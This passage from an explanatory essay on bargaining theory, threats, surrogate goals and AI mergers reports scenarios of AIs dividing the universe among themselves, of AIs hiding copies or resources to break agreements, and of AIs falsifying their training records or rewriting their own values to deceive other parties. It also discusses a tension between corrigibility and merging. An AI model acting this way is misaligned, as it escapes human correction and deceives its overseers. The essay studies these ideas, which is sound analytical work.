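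Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, had already shown why this is usually true. Two sides can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it. With even odds, fighting is worth $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If one side has an 80 per cent chance of winning, fighting is worth $60 to that side and nothing to the other, so both prefer any split that gives the stronger side more than $60 and the weaker side something. A side that is better at fighting gets better terms, but it still prefers some deals to a fight.

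If side A would beat side B with probability *p*, and fighting would cost them *a* and *b* respectively, as fractions of the prize, both prefer a peaceful deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Even if fighting cost A nothing, B would concede something to avoid its own costs. This holds if the sides can divide the prize, neither likes risk for its own sake and neither enjoys fighting.

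This answers Caplan's point about comparative advantage. His point about the willing combatant is harder to dismiss, because people may fail to find or keep a deal that would suit them both. If each side in Fearon's example is certain of victory, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. A deal may also fail because one side would later break it. For example, a state that is growing stronger may be unable to convince its declining neighbour that it won't use that strength.

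Fearon is less convinced that wars happen because some prizes can't be divided. The parties can usually add a side payment, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done with construction contracts. Enforceable contracts between AI systems would help with broken promises, but they wouldn't by themselves reveal who was bluffing.

### The Nash bargaining solution

When many deals would suit both sides, they still have to choose one. The best-known rule for choosing is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It selects the deal that gives the highest product of the two parties' gains, with each gain measured from that party's disagreement point, or fallback.

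Suppose two parties with linear utilities are dividing 100 units. If their fallbacks are *d* and *e*, the first party's share *x* maximises (*x* − *d*)(100 − *x* − *e*). The product is highest when the two gains are equal, so *x* = (100 + *d* − *e*)/2.

| Fallbacks | Gain to each party | Final split |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 40 | 50 / 50 |
| 40 and 10 | 25 | 65 / 35 |
| 10 and −10 | 50 | 60 / 40 |
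| −10 and −10 | 60 | 50 / 50 |

In the second row, one party's fallback is four times as good as the other's, but its final share is less than twice as large. The weaker party does fairly well because a fight would waste half of the resources, and the rule splits the savings from avoiding it equally. If a fight wasted nothing, the fallbacks would add up to 100 and each party would get only its fallback.

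The weaker side can do even better when the parties care about different things. Tomasik gives his deep ecologists an 80 per cent chance of winning and his animal welfarists 20 per cent. Each group can first give up what matters least to it. On the curve he chose, the Nash solution gives the welfarists about 34, a gain of 14 over their fallback of 20, and the ecologists about 88, a gain of 8 over their fallback of 80.

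*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives two reasons to take the rule seriously. First, it is the only rule that meets four conditions: it never leaves a mutual gain unused, it treats parties in identical positions alike, it doesn't depend on the scale used for anyone's utility, and its outcome doesn't change when an option the parties would have rejected is removed. Second, it predicts what two very patient bargainers would agree on if they took turns making offers.

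### Why there is no agreed rule

The main alternative to the Nash bargaining solution is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The two give the same split when utilities are linear and there is one resource to divide, but they can differ when one side has saturating values.

In one example, two parties divide 100 units, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The first party values every unit at 1, while the second values each unit at 5 but has no use for more than 20. The Nash solution gives the second party all 20 units, so it scores 100 and the first party scores 80. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the second party only 16.7 units, so both score about 83. People who care most about equal concessions may prefer the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, though it gives the first party 3.3 units that the second values five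 times as much.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also breaks Nash's fourth condition. If a law stopped the first party from holding more than 90 units, the rule would give the second party 18.2 units instead of 16.7, even though the original split would still be legal. Its defenders reply that the best a party could have hoped for is relevant to what it should get. As *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains, the conditions that both rules share don't single out one solution. Each rule follows from adding a different condition, and both of these added conditions seem reasonable.

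*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows how three rules can disagree in a small game. Two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, they score 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they score 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. Maximizing the total score leads to Bach, and maximizing the worse-off player's score leads to Stravinsky. Maximizing the product of the expected scores leads to a fair coin toss between the two, which gives expected scores of 3 and 1.5.

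Two companies could each train an AI agent to cooperate by a sensible rule, and the agents could still end up with nothing. Stastny and colleagues found such failures in simulated games. Agents that could switch between rules cooperated more but were also easier to exploit.

A bargaining rule must also be acceptable to powerful parties. *Gains from trade*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a republic that spans the galaxy bargaining with a slug that may own one leaf. If they put both utilities on the same scale and maximised the sum, much of the galaxy's output would go to the slug. The essay instead proposes scaling each party's utility by how much that party would gain from controlling everything the other has. Dai pointed out a strange result of this scaling, which is that if Alice and Carol both have linear utilities, whoever owns slightly more gets everything.

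### Threats

In the third row of the table, the first party's own fallback hasn't changed, but it gets 60 units instead of 50 because it has found a credible way to push the other's fallback from 10 to −10. *Gains from trade* distinguishes threats from offers by their effect on the other party's default position, which a credible offer improves and a credible threat worsens.

Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice commits to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. In a moral trade, by contrast, both parties are glad they could deal with each other.

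Trade and extortion can be hard to tell apart from outside. If Kaufman's neighbour invented his building plan to get the fee, he is doing much the same as Alice.

In Nash's model the parties always reach agreement, so nobody has to carry out a threat. Real bargainers can misjudge each other, as states do in Fearon's model. Alice may wrongly expect Bob to give in. When he refuses, she may hurt the animals because her commitment leaves her no choice or because she wants others to believe her next threat.

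Even a few such failures could outweigh all the gains from trade. Suppose, for illustration, that people spend 99 per cent of resources on good things and 1 per cent on carrying out threats. If a unit spent on harm does 100 times as much bad as an ordinary unit does good, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, slightly worse than nothing. Forethought gives several reasons why harm might count this heavily. On some moral views, suffering counts for more than happiness, and on some there is a limit to how good the world can be but no limit to how bad. Terrible things may also take far fewer resources to make than anything that would compensate for them.

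People with scruples can lose even if nobody carries out a threat. In the third row, a party that refuses to make threats gets 40 units instead of 50. If it made the same threat in return, as in the fourth row, it would get 50 again, but both sides would end up at −10 if bargaining broke down. Forethought worries that people with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion.

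Forethought is unsure whether all parties would agree to an effective law against threats, or whether such a law would last. Those who expect to gain from threats would have a reason to oppose it. There is also little public research on threats, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them. This makes it very hard to judge how common threats would be.

### Surrogate goals

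Surrogate goals are a proposed way to make threats less harmful when someone carries them out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it the following year. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests giving an agent an extra, "meaningless" goal, in the hope that others will threaten that goal instead of the things the agent was originally meant to protect.

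In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe a rival who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob has handed such decisions to an AI agent, which he instructs to care as much about the rival burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to herself and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

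The rival is no worse off than before, so she has no reason to object. If Bob's agent had instead committed to ignoring all threats, she would have lost her leverage. Bob also doesn't need to estimate how strong his bargaining position is, as he would if he tried to buy her off.

But surrogate goals don't prevent extortion. Bob is as likely to lose the market as he was before. For the surrogate goal to work, his rival must also believe that the agent cares about the burnt money, and even then she has no particular reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats to run advertisements, but then a rival who didn't know about the surrogate goal would face a more stubborn agent and might do more real harm.

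Uncertainty adds to this problem. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) considers a threatener who privately knows how much each threat would harm her, for example by damaging her reputation. The target then finds it hard to choose a surrogate goal that attracts the threats without leaving the threatener worse off.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn money, and measured how often a model gave in to each. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning a model worked much better, as did splitting the task into three steps in which the model spots a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary one, and then responds to the rewritten version. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects in situations where money might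 burn but nobody made a threat.

These results show that an agent can treat the two kinds of threat alike when it can only give in or refuse. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may well do better. But the experiment didn't include a live opponent who could choose which threat to make. It is also unclear what a matching response would be when the target has other options, such as running its own advertisements.

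### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, an agreement that leaves every party at least as well off as it would otherwise have been, however the original conflict would have turned out. Such agreements are useful when the parties can't agree about what would happen without a deal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve and disaster follows if both dare. If each expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who wins.

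In their version, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player 0. Without a contract, the second player would never concede, because swerving always gives them more. But the total of 8 is the highest in the game, and a contract can make use of it. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and the contract turns each pair of answers into real moves and payments.

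| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second actually swerves and the first gives back 3 of the 8 units. If both write "dare", a lottery under the contract decides whether they actually collide or both swerve, which gives each an expected payoff of −2.

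Every payoff under the contract is half the original plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic choice as before and should make it in the same way. A player who expected to win by daring can still expect to win, and loses nothing by signing. The players can therefore sign without settling who would have backed down.

This reasoning depends on two assumptions, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) sets out. Players ignore any move that is always worse for them than another, and they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption could fail if a player became bolder because a collision would now be less harmful. The contract must also bind both players before they start. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a different method. Each side's program bargains as it normally would, and if the result is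 wasteful and both programs allow renegotiation, they move to an outcome that is better for both sides.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of contract on randomly generated two-player games. Contracts that allowed payments produced safe improvements much more often than earlier methods, and the gains were larger. But a game often has many safe improvements, and the players may disagree about which one to adopt. Payments tended to make agreement harder, because they let the players divide the gains in more ways.

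These contracts make conflict less destructive, but they largely preserve the original balance of power. A weak group that expected to back down would still back down, though it might get 3 instead of 1 while the stronger side kept its 5.

### Concentrated power, majority bans and timing

Concentrated power is one of two further obstacles that Forethought names. If only a few people hold power, the correct moral view may have no supporters among them. Suppose one person in a million holds that view. A ruling council of 100 people chosen at random would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a person, so even a perfectly fair bargain within the council would probably do nothing for the view. Concentrated power therefore reduces both the number of independent decision-makers and the range of values they can bring to a deal.

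Spreading power widely doesn't solve the problem if a majority can ban what a minority values. The minority might own a tenth of all resources and still be unable to use them for the one thing it wants. In the Nash example, its fallback would drop from 10 to 0, and its share would fall from 50 to 45. A right that the majority can't vote away would keep that fallback at 10. Voters may also support a ban mainly to show loyalty to their group, even if they don't strongly object to what it prohibits.

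The result also depends on when the parties bargain, since growing rich may make people's values more linear in resources. While they are fairly poor, they might give up distant galaxies for guaranteed comfort. Once they are rich, only the galaxies are left to bargain over. A group that wants as many galaxies as possible should therefore try to bargain early. This conflicts with Tomasik's advice that a growing movement wait until it is stronger. A growing movement that wants galaxies would have to weigh its likely growth against how much more it would have to give up for them later.

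### How good a future can bargaining produce?

Forethought asks whether trade and compromise would lead to a "mostly-great" future, one that achieves most of the value possible on the correct moral view. The answer depends on whether that view is bounded, meaning that it limits how good the world can be, and on how it weighs good things against bad ones. For the middle column of the table, Forethought assumes that people use a small but meaningful fraction of all resources to carry out threats.

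| If the correct moral view is... | With some carried-out threats | With threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, with one total for good and bad, and bads not much weightier | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, with one total, and bads much weightier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, with separate totals for good and bad | Unlikely | Likely |
| Unbounded and linear, with bads not much weightier | Uncertain | Unlikely without good hybrids |
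| Unbounded and linear, with bads much weightier | Unlikely | Unlikely without good hybrids |

The third row may seem surprising. If good and bad have separate totals and each has a limit, a civilisation that fills many galaxies could easily reach both limits. The good things would then at best cancel out the bad ones, even if there were far more good things than bad. If only the good total had a limit, the future would probably be worse than nothing.

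Preventing threats isn't enough for the linear views, because they gain little from trade unless a good hybrid exists. Forethought calls the fourth row's outcome uncertain because such a hybrid might exist.

Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices, because nobody knows which moral view is correct and carrying out threats leads to bad outcomes by the standards of most views. That seems right if threats would otherwise be common enough to matter. The estimates depend heavily on this assumption, and Forethought says it hasn't looked closely into how likely threats are.

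## Models of merged utility functions

After any of the bargains described so far, the parties remain separate and still want different things, so each has to keep checking that the others are doing what they promised. A merger replaces the parties with one agent. Whether AI systems would choose to merge depends on how its drawbacks compare with those of trading. How much of each party's values survives depends on the goal they agree on.

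### Why AI systems might merge

Dai began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain over deals and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. These problems continue for as long as they trade. A merger avoids some of them but increases agency costs, which arise when people who act for an organisation pursue their own interests instead. For example, staff may avoid work, managers may expand their departments for status, and the owners have to pay for supervision.

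Two AIs would face the same trading costs, but Dai thought they could merge without the lasting agency costs. They would build a third AI whose goal was a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it all their information and physical assets. Each would need to check the new AI's goal only once, while they were building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

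He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent, because this would give its members the most from cooperating.

Minds that can't build a joint successor might get the same result by rewriting themselves to share one goal, with a trusted third party checking that they all did so. Once only two such groups remained, no third party would be left to check them, so Dai thought the process might stop there.

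The argument assumes that an intelligent agent maximises a utility function, which Dai himself had questioned. For example, an agent might want answers to philosophical questions, which is hard to describe as maximising anything. He suggested that such an agent could satisfy those goals first and then pursue the rest by maximising, but the first step might take a very long time. An agent still working out what to value would have no final utility function to contribute, and if it merged early it would have to guess at one.

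### Merged AIs and the law

Robin Hanson compared people in a world of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees don't need the locals to share their values, as long as the locals respect their property. Hanson thought people could live comfortably on their savings for a long time if the robots kept peace among themselves with the same laws they applied to people.

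Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) challenges this. AIs that could merge their utility functions would have no reason to use laws to keep peace among themselves, let alone the same laws that protect people. Dai inferred that trying to carry today's legal institutions into the AI era would probably be futile.

The inference is strongest if all the AIs merge. If several blocs remained, they might still need rules for dealing with each other, and people might benefit from those rules. People could also be safe without laws if an AI that cared about them joined the merger and secured them enough weight in the successor's goal. People with no such AI would be most at risk, since they would have neither protection. One reader of the post doubted that AI would cause such a sharp break, because most technologies haven't disrupted centuries-old trends in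 conflict resolution.

Dai also concluded that a corrigible AI, meaning one that people can shut down or change, probably couldn't merge with an AI that wasn't corrigible or that answered to different people. The other AI would have little reason to put its resources into a successor that the corrigible AI's owners could switch off. This matters for AI safety because many researchers want AI systems to be corrigible. If merging brings a large advantage, people may have to choose between an AI they can correct and one that can join the strongest coalition.

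### Harsanyi's theorem

A successor could have another kind of goal, such as maximising the product of the founders' gains. The usual reason to expect a weighted sum instead is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

Harsanyi assumed that each party, and the group as a whole, ranks gambles by their expected utility. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains two of the conditions behind this assumption. Independence means that if one prospect is better than another, adding the same chance of a third prospect to both doesn't change which is better. Continuity rules out infinite differences in value. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be better than B, and another must be worse.

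Harsanyi also assumed that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group. With two parties who agree about all the probabilities, it follows that the group's utility function must be

*W* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂,

apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice. *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the parties' utility functions, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are their weights.

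To see why, suppose each party's utility is 1 if it gets everything and 0 if it gets nothing. The group scores a world where the first party gets everything at 0.7, a world where the second party gets everything at 0.3, and a world where neither gets anything at 0. A compromise gives each party a utility of 0.5 for certain. Each party is indifferent between this compromise and a fair coin toss where the winner gets everything, so the group must be indifferent too. The group's score for the coin toss is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, so its score for the compromise must also be 0.5. This equals the sum of the parties' utilities weighted by 0.7 and 0.3. A suitable gamble fixes the group's score for other compromises in the same way.

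A successor that maximised the product of the two utilities would fail this test. It would score the compromise at 0.25 but the coin toss at 0, because one party gets nothing whichever way the coin lands. It would therefore choose the compromise, even though both founders were indifferent between the two options.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the founders have to bargain over them. The weights also have no meaning until the founders agree on a scale for each party's utility. If they measured the first party's utility from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, they would have to divide its weight by 100 to leave the successor's choices unchanged.

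### Dividing one unit of resources

Suppose a merged agent has one unit of resources to divide between the projects of two founders, whose utility functions have weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The first founder's projects get a share *x*, and the second's get 1 − *x*.

If both founders have linear values, the agent maximises 0.7*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*), which equals 0.3 + 0.4*x*. This increases with *x*, so the agent gives everything to the first founder's projects.

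Now suppose both founders have saturating values, and each one's utility is the square root of its share. The agent maximises 0.7√*x* + 0.3√(1 − *x*). This total is highest when a small increase in either founder's share would add the same amount to it, which happens when 0.7/√*x* = 0.3/√(1 − *x*). Squaring both sides gives *x*/(1 − *x*) = 49/9, so *x* = 49/58, or about 84.5 per cent. The second founder gets 15.5 per cent of the resources but 39 per cent of the utility it would have with all of them.

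| Weights | First founder's share, linear values | First founder's share, square-root values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Any share is equally good | 50% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 100% | 69.2% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 100% | 84.5% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 100% | 98.8% |

The second row matters for a well-known version of the merger idea, which Scott Alexander describes in a passage quoted in LessWrong's entry on *values handshakes*. He imagines two superintelligences that could both predict who would win a war between them. They could merge into one superintelligence that shared both sets of values in proportion to each side's strength, instead of fighting or giving each side half the universe.

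Suppose one side has a 60 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy nothing. If both sides have square-root values, both would prefer a merger with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to fighting. The weaker side would get 30.8 per cent of the resources, which is worth 0.55 to it, compared with 0.4 from fighting. The stronger side would get 0.83 instead of 0.6. With linear values, the weaker side would reject these weights, just as the wisdom group would reject 0.8 and 0.2. A merger "in proportion to strength" therefore needs different weights for different kinds of values.

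A weak founder can still get everything it wants if its wants are modest. If the second founder in the 0.7 and 0.3 merger needed only 5 per cent of the resources to be fully satisfied, those resources would add 20 times as much to its utility as to a linear founder's. The agent would therefore give the second founder that 5 per cent first and spend the other 95 per cent on the first founder's projects.

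One merged agent might fill the universe with a single founder's projects, while another with the same weights might build two very different kinds of society, though each is a single decision-maker.

### When trade and merger reach the same outcome

Suppose two parties with linear values each own 50 galaxies, 25 suited to the first party's projects and 25 to the second's. A galaxy produces 1.2 units of value for the party it suits and 0.8 for the other, so each party gets 50 units from the galaxies it owns. If they swap the galaxies that don't suit them, each gets 60 units.

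If they instead merge with equal weights, the successor uses each galaxy for the party it suits. Both parties again score 60, and the galaxies end up exactly as they would after the swap. Any weight for the first party between 0.4 and 0.6 gives the same result. Above 0.6, the successor uses all hundred galaxies for the first party, and below 0.4, for the second.

This match between trade and merger is quite general. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) explain in *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* that every Pareto-optimal outcome maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, as long as the set of outcomes meets two standard conditions. If you plot each possible outcome as a point, with one party's utility on each axis, the set of points must include its own edge, and it must be convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two possible points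 is also possible. The set is convex when the parties can divide resources as finely as they like and their values are linear or saturating, or when they can use lotteries to choose between outcomes.

At any efficient point on the edge of a convex set, a straight line can touch the set without cutting through it, and the line's slope gives the weights in the merged utility function. For example, suppose each of two parties has utility equal to the square root of its resources, and they trade until they hold 60 and 40 per cent of the total. A merged agent with weights of about 0.55 and 0.45 would choose the same split.

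Conversely, maximising a weighted sum gives a Pareto-efficient outcome if every party's weight is above zero. Any Pareto improvement would raise the weighted sum, so the agent would already have made it. But an agent that gave a party no weight would have no reason to help it, even when doing so would harm no one else. Che and colleagues solve this by maximising in rounds. The agent first does its best for the parties with priority, then uses the interests of the others to choose among the options that tie. A party in the last round is helped only when this doesn't make the earlier ones worse off. They compare this to the way Columbia University assigns student housing, where groups of students take turns choosing a suite.

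Merging also causes a problem when two parties with linear utilities want exactly the same resources. They could agree to split them 60 to 40, but no weights would make a merged agent prefer that split. With equal weights, it would be indifferent between that split and giving everything to one side. The parties would have to give the agent the split as a separate instruction.

Separate agents can also adopt a merged utility function while each keeps control of its own resources. Oesterheld discusses agents in distant civilisations who can never meet, in a paper on the kind of evidential cooperation that Forethought discusses. He argues that to get all the gains from trade, the collaborators should all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. Each agent would then use its resources partly for other agents' values.

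### What a merger gives up

Trade and merger match only if the parties have the same beliefs, fixed values and a complete list of the options. In practice, none of these conditions is likely to hold for long.

Suppose the happiness and wisdom groups have divided their hundred star systems, and someone then invents a new kind of mind that neither group had imagined. Each group can decide for itself whether to create such minds. If they had merged instead, their successor would decide, using a utility function that the groups wrote before they knew such minds were possible.

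The wisdom group might also conclude, after a century of reflection, that wisdom is worth little to an unhappy person. If it had kept its own fifty systems, it could give them a new goal. The successor would have no reason to change course, since abandoning the old ideal of wisdom would score badly on the goal it already has. The founders could allow each other to revise their parts of that goal, but each would then have a reason to claim that its values had become ten times as intense, because this would bring it more resources.

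Mistakes are also harder to correct after a merger. Suppose the wisdom group's AI measures wisdom by counting books. If the groups divide the systems, the mistake spoils at most fifty of them, and the wisdom group can replace its AI when it notices. A merged agent could make the same mistake in all hundred. The founders could make the successor corrigible, but they would have to agree on who could correct it, and each might try to use that power to favour its own values.

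For these reasons, parties who could merge may still prefer to keep some power of their own, even if this wastes some resources. Similarly, people put up with the delays of democratic government because they don't trust any one group with complete control.

The parties can also build a joint successor without merging their goals. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which three AIs negotiate over the universe. They agree that Deep-2 will get 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 will get 25 per cent, and Elara-3 will manage the remaining 25 per cent for the United States and its allies. Together they design a fourth AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the agreement. Each of the three is then free to use its share as it likes.

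In the story, enforcing the agreement requires running Consensus-1 on most of the world's AI chips, and the AIs expect to need almost a year to manufacture suitable ones. Even then, they aren't certain that they have built the agreement into its goals. Although the story doesn't show what real AIs would do, it suggests a gap in Dai's argument. If AIs can verify a successor once and then trust it to maximise a merged goal, they could presumably also verify an enforcer once and then trust it to protect a division. This would remove much of the difficulty of enforcing contracts, which was one of the main reasons to merge. The AIs would still have to bargain over new deals, and each would still lack information that the others have.

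### The 60 per cent case

Dai soon found a case in which two AIs would refuse to merge into one that maximises a weighted sum of their utility functions. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai 2008), one AI wants only paperclips and the other wants only staples. Each scores 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its chosen item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a war that ruins them both or if each converts half the universe.

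Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI build a successor that maximises the sum of their utilities. If the successor has, say, a 95 per cent chance of success with paperclips and a 94 per cent chance with staples, it will always choose paperclips. If the staple AI knows this in advance, it will refuse to merge. Giving staples slightly more weight doesn't help, because the successor would then always choose staples and the paperclip AI would refuse.

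The difficulty arises because getting half of the universe is worth nothing to either AI, so the possible outcomes don't form a convex set. If each AI needed only 45 per cent of the universe, the same simple sum would work. The successor would score 2 by satisfying both goals, and the universe would contain large numbers of both paperclips and staples.

The two AIs can solve the problem with a lottery. Before building the successor, they hand their power to a process they both trust. The process tosses a fair coin, then builds an AI that pursues only the winner's goal. The lottery gives the paperclip AI a 47.5 per cent chance of success and the staple AI a 47 per cent chance. If a war would give each only a 40 per cent chance, both should agree to the lottery.

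Two AIs could hold a lottery instead of fighting, with the odds adjusted if one is stronger. Gatlen (2025), in *AI-2027 Response*, considers two AIs that would destroy each other half the time if they fought. The stronger would win 40 per cent of the time and the weaker 10 per cent. A lottery that deletes the weaker AI with 80 per cent probability and the stronger with 20 per cent would double each one's chance of survival. Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer this to building a successor with mixed values, though the lottery would not blend their goals.

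The lottery must be binding, because the loser has a strong reason to break the agreement. In the discussion of his 2019 post, Dai gave the example of a country that has a 90 per cent chance of conquering its neighbour in a war that would cost each side $1 trillion. The two countries could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead. But if nobody can enforce the result, the stronger country will go to war anyway when it loses the roll. The neighbour's chance of falling under foreign rule would then rise from 90 to 99 per cent, so it would never agree to roll the die. Gatlen sees the same difficulty for AIs, because there may be no third party powerful enough to make sure that the loser disappears.

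### Can a successor prefer the coin toss?

Dai also considered what kind of successor would want to toss the coin. The two founders would want it to prefer a fair toss between paperclips and staples to getting either one for certain. A successor that follows standard decision theory can't have that preference, because under that theory a gamble is never better than the best of its possible outcomes.

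Dai concluded that two AIs that are rational by the usual definition might agree to merge only into one that isn't. He suggested that the usual definition was made for individuals, whereas an AI may have to represent a whole group. This becomes a problem when the founders want a single AI to keep treating them fairly in decisions they can't foresee. They avoid the problem if they toss the coin before building the successor, because it then has one ordinary goal.

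An agent that preferred coin tosses could waste its resources. Suppose the coin lands on paperclips. If the agent still prefers a new toss to certain paperclips, it will pay a small fee to toss again. If the coin then lands on staples, it will pay for another toss, and so on.

*On The Independence Axiom* describes a way to avoid this problem. In 1988, Peter Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and, at each step, considers only what is still possible. An agent can therefore violate independence safely if it drops the second condition. Edward McClennen used the term "resolute choice" for picking the best overall plan at the start and sticking to it. A resolute successor would toss the coin once and, if it came up paperclips, make paperclips, because the staple AI had already had its fair chance.

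### Do today's AI systems have utility functions?

Several critics of Dai's argument doubt that merging would be as simple as adding two formulas, because a large language model is a neural network that developers train, with no utility function written into it. If the model has goals, they are somewhere among its billions of numerical settings.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether language models behave as if they had utility functions. The researchers asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then fitted a utility function to each model's answers, allowing for some randomness. These functions predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models were also more decisive and gave more consistent answers to different versions of the same question.

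More recent results make it harder to see these functions as fixed goals. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable across deployment contexts, but the rates at which it would trade one outcome for another shifted by large factors. The shifts were greatest for subjective questions about harm, self-preservation and fairness between groups.

A weighted sum depends on these exchange rates. Suppose two AIs with linear values merge with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, chosen from tests in one context. If the second AI valued the same resources three times as highly in another context, its weighted value would be 0.9 against the first's 0.7, and the merged agent would give all its resources to the second AI's projects instead of the first's.

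It is also unclear whether these preferences motivate the models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models outcomes they had ranked highly as a reward for good work. They concluded that coherent choices in a test aren't evidence that the same preferences affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. If they are right, two AIs that merged the utility functions inferred from such tests might build a successor with goals that neither had acted on.

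People who want an AI to merge their values with somebody else's face a similar problem. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six language models for numerical judgments of people's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a person would pay for an option. They found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers, even approximately. An AI that can't value hotel rooms consistently probably can't yet give a successor an accurate utility function for a person's moral ideals.

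These studies are evidence against mergers between today's models, at least by adding up their measured utilities. They are weaker evidence about the much more advanced AIs that Dai had in mind. Larger models tend to make more coherent choices, which gives his argument some support, though a model can be coherent in one test and still behave differently in another context.

### Building a successor without a utility function

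Dai had expected this objection and said that utility functions were only an example. He thought that AIs might be able to find the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes. They could then build a successor that ran both parts and maximised a weighted average of the results, but they would probably have to understand how those parts worked to agree on the weights. Dai expected that if some AIs had values that were easy to separate from the rest of the system, those AIs would merge and outcompete the others.

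He also thought that AIs would probably end up with explicit values as they improved themselves, because an AI with a clear record of its goals is harder to manipulate and less likely to drift from them.

He also replied, more generally, that AIs don't need utility functions to merge. They can negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between their own, whatever form those values take. The closest human equivalent may be raising children, though parents usually hand over their wealth as late as possible, while merging AIs would hand over everything as soon as the successor was ready.

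Another objection is that software can break its promises more easily than people can. A program can copy itself to computers all over the world, while a person has only one body and so finds it hard to hide from the police. Dai answers with a procedure he credits to Tim Freeman, in which an AI that wants others to trust it agrees to be replaced. Both sides watch as a new AI is built to run the agreed code, and the old AI then transfers all its resources to the new one and shuts down. A hidden copy of the old AI might survive, but it would have little left to fight with unless it had also hidden resources or kept a secret way into the new system.

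This makes promises easier to trust, but both sides still have to understand what they are building. Gatlen doubts that a weaker AI could tell whether a much stronger one was deceiving it during the construction. In the same way, someone buying a used car from a mechanic might refuse a fair price because the car could have hidden faults. Gatlen also thinks that an AI's values may be too mixed up with the rest of its network for anyone to extract them in a reasonable time. For the advanced AI in his example, he estimates a chance of about 90 per cent that extracting them with more than 99 per cent accuracy would take over a year. He is guessing, and he admits that his knowledge of verifiable contracts is limited, but he identifies a step that Dai's original argument left out.

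An AI might also change its values to get better terms. It could say that it would be furious with anything less than half of the universe, then rewrite itself to make this true before anyone inspected its code. Dai suggested that the other side could use records of the AI's training to work out what it originally wanted. That might not be enough, because the AI might be as good at falsifying those records as the other side was at reading them.

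AIs with simple goals would find most of these steps easier. A desire for paperclips takes very little code to describe, while nobody has written down everything people care about. Dai considers this a problem, because people and the AIs that represent them may feel pressure to simplify their values to join a powerful coalition. Some values could then disappear before anyone had bargained over their weights.

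Agents may be able to avoid this competition by agreement, since few of them want to simplify their own goals. An AI could also ask for something simple on people's behalf, such as keeping them alive and giving them a share of the resources later. A successor could do this without a complete description of human values, and people could still decide for themselves how to use their share.

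## Models of how shares change after a deal

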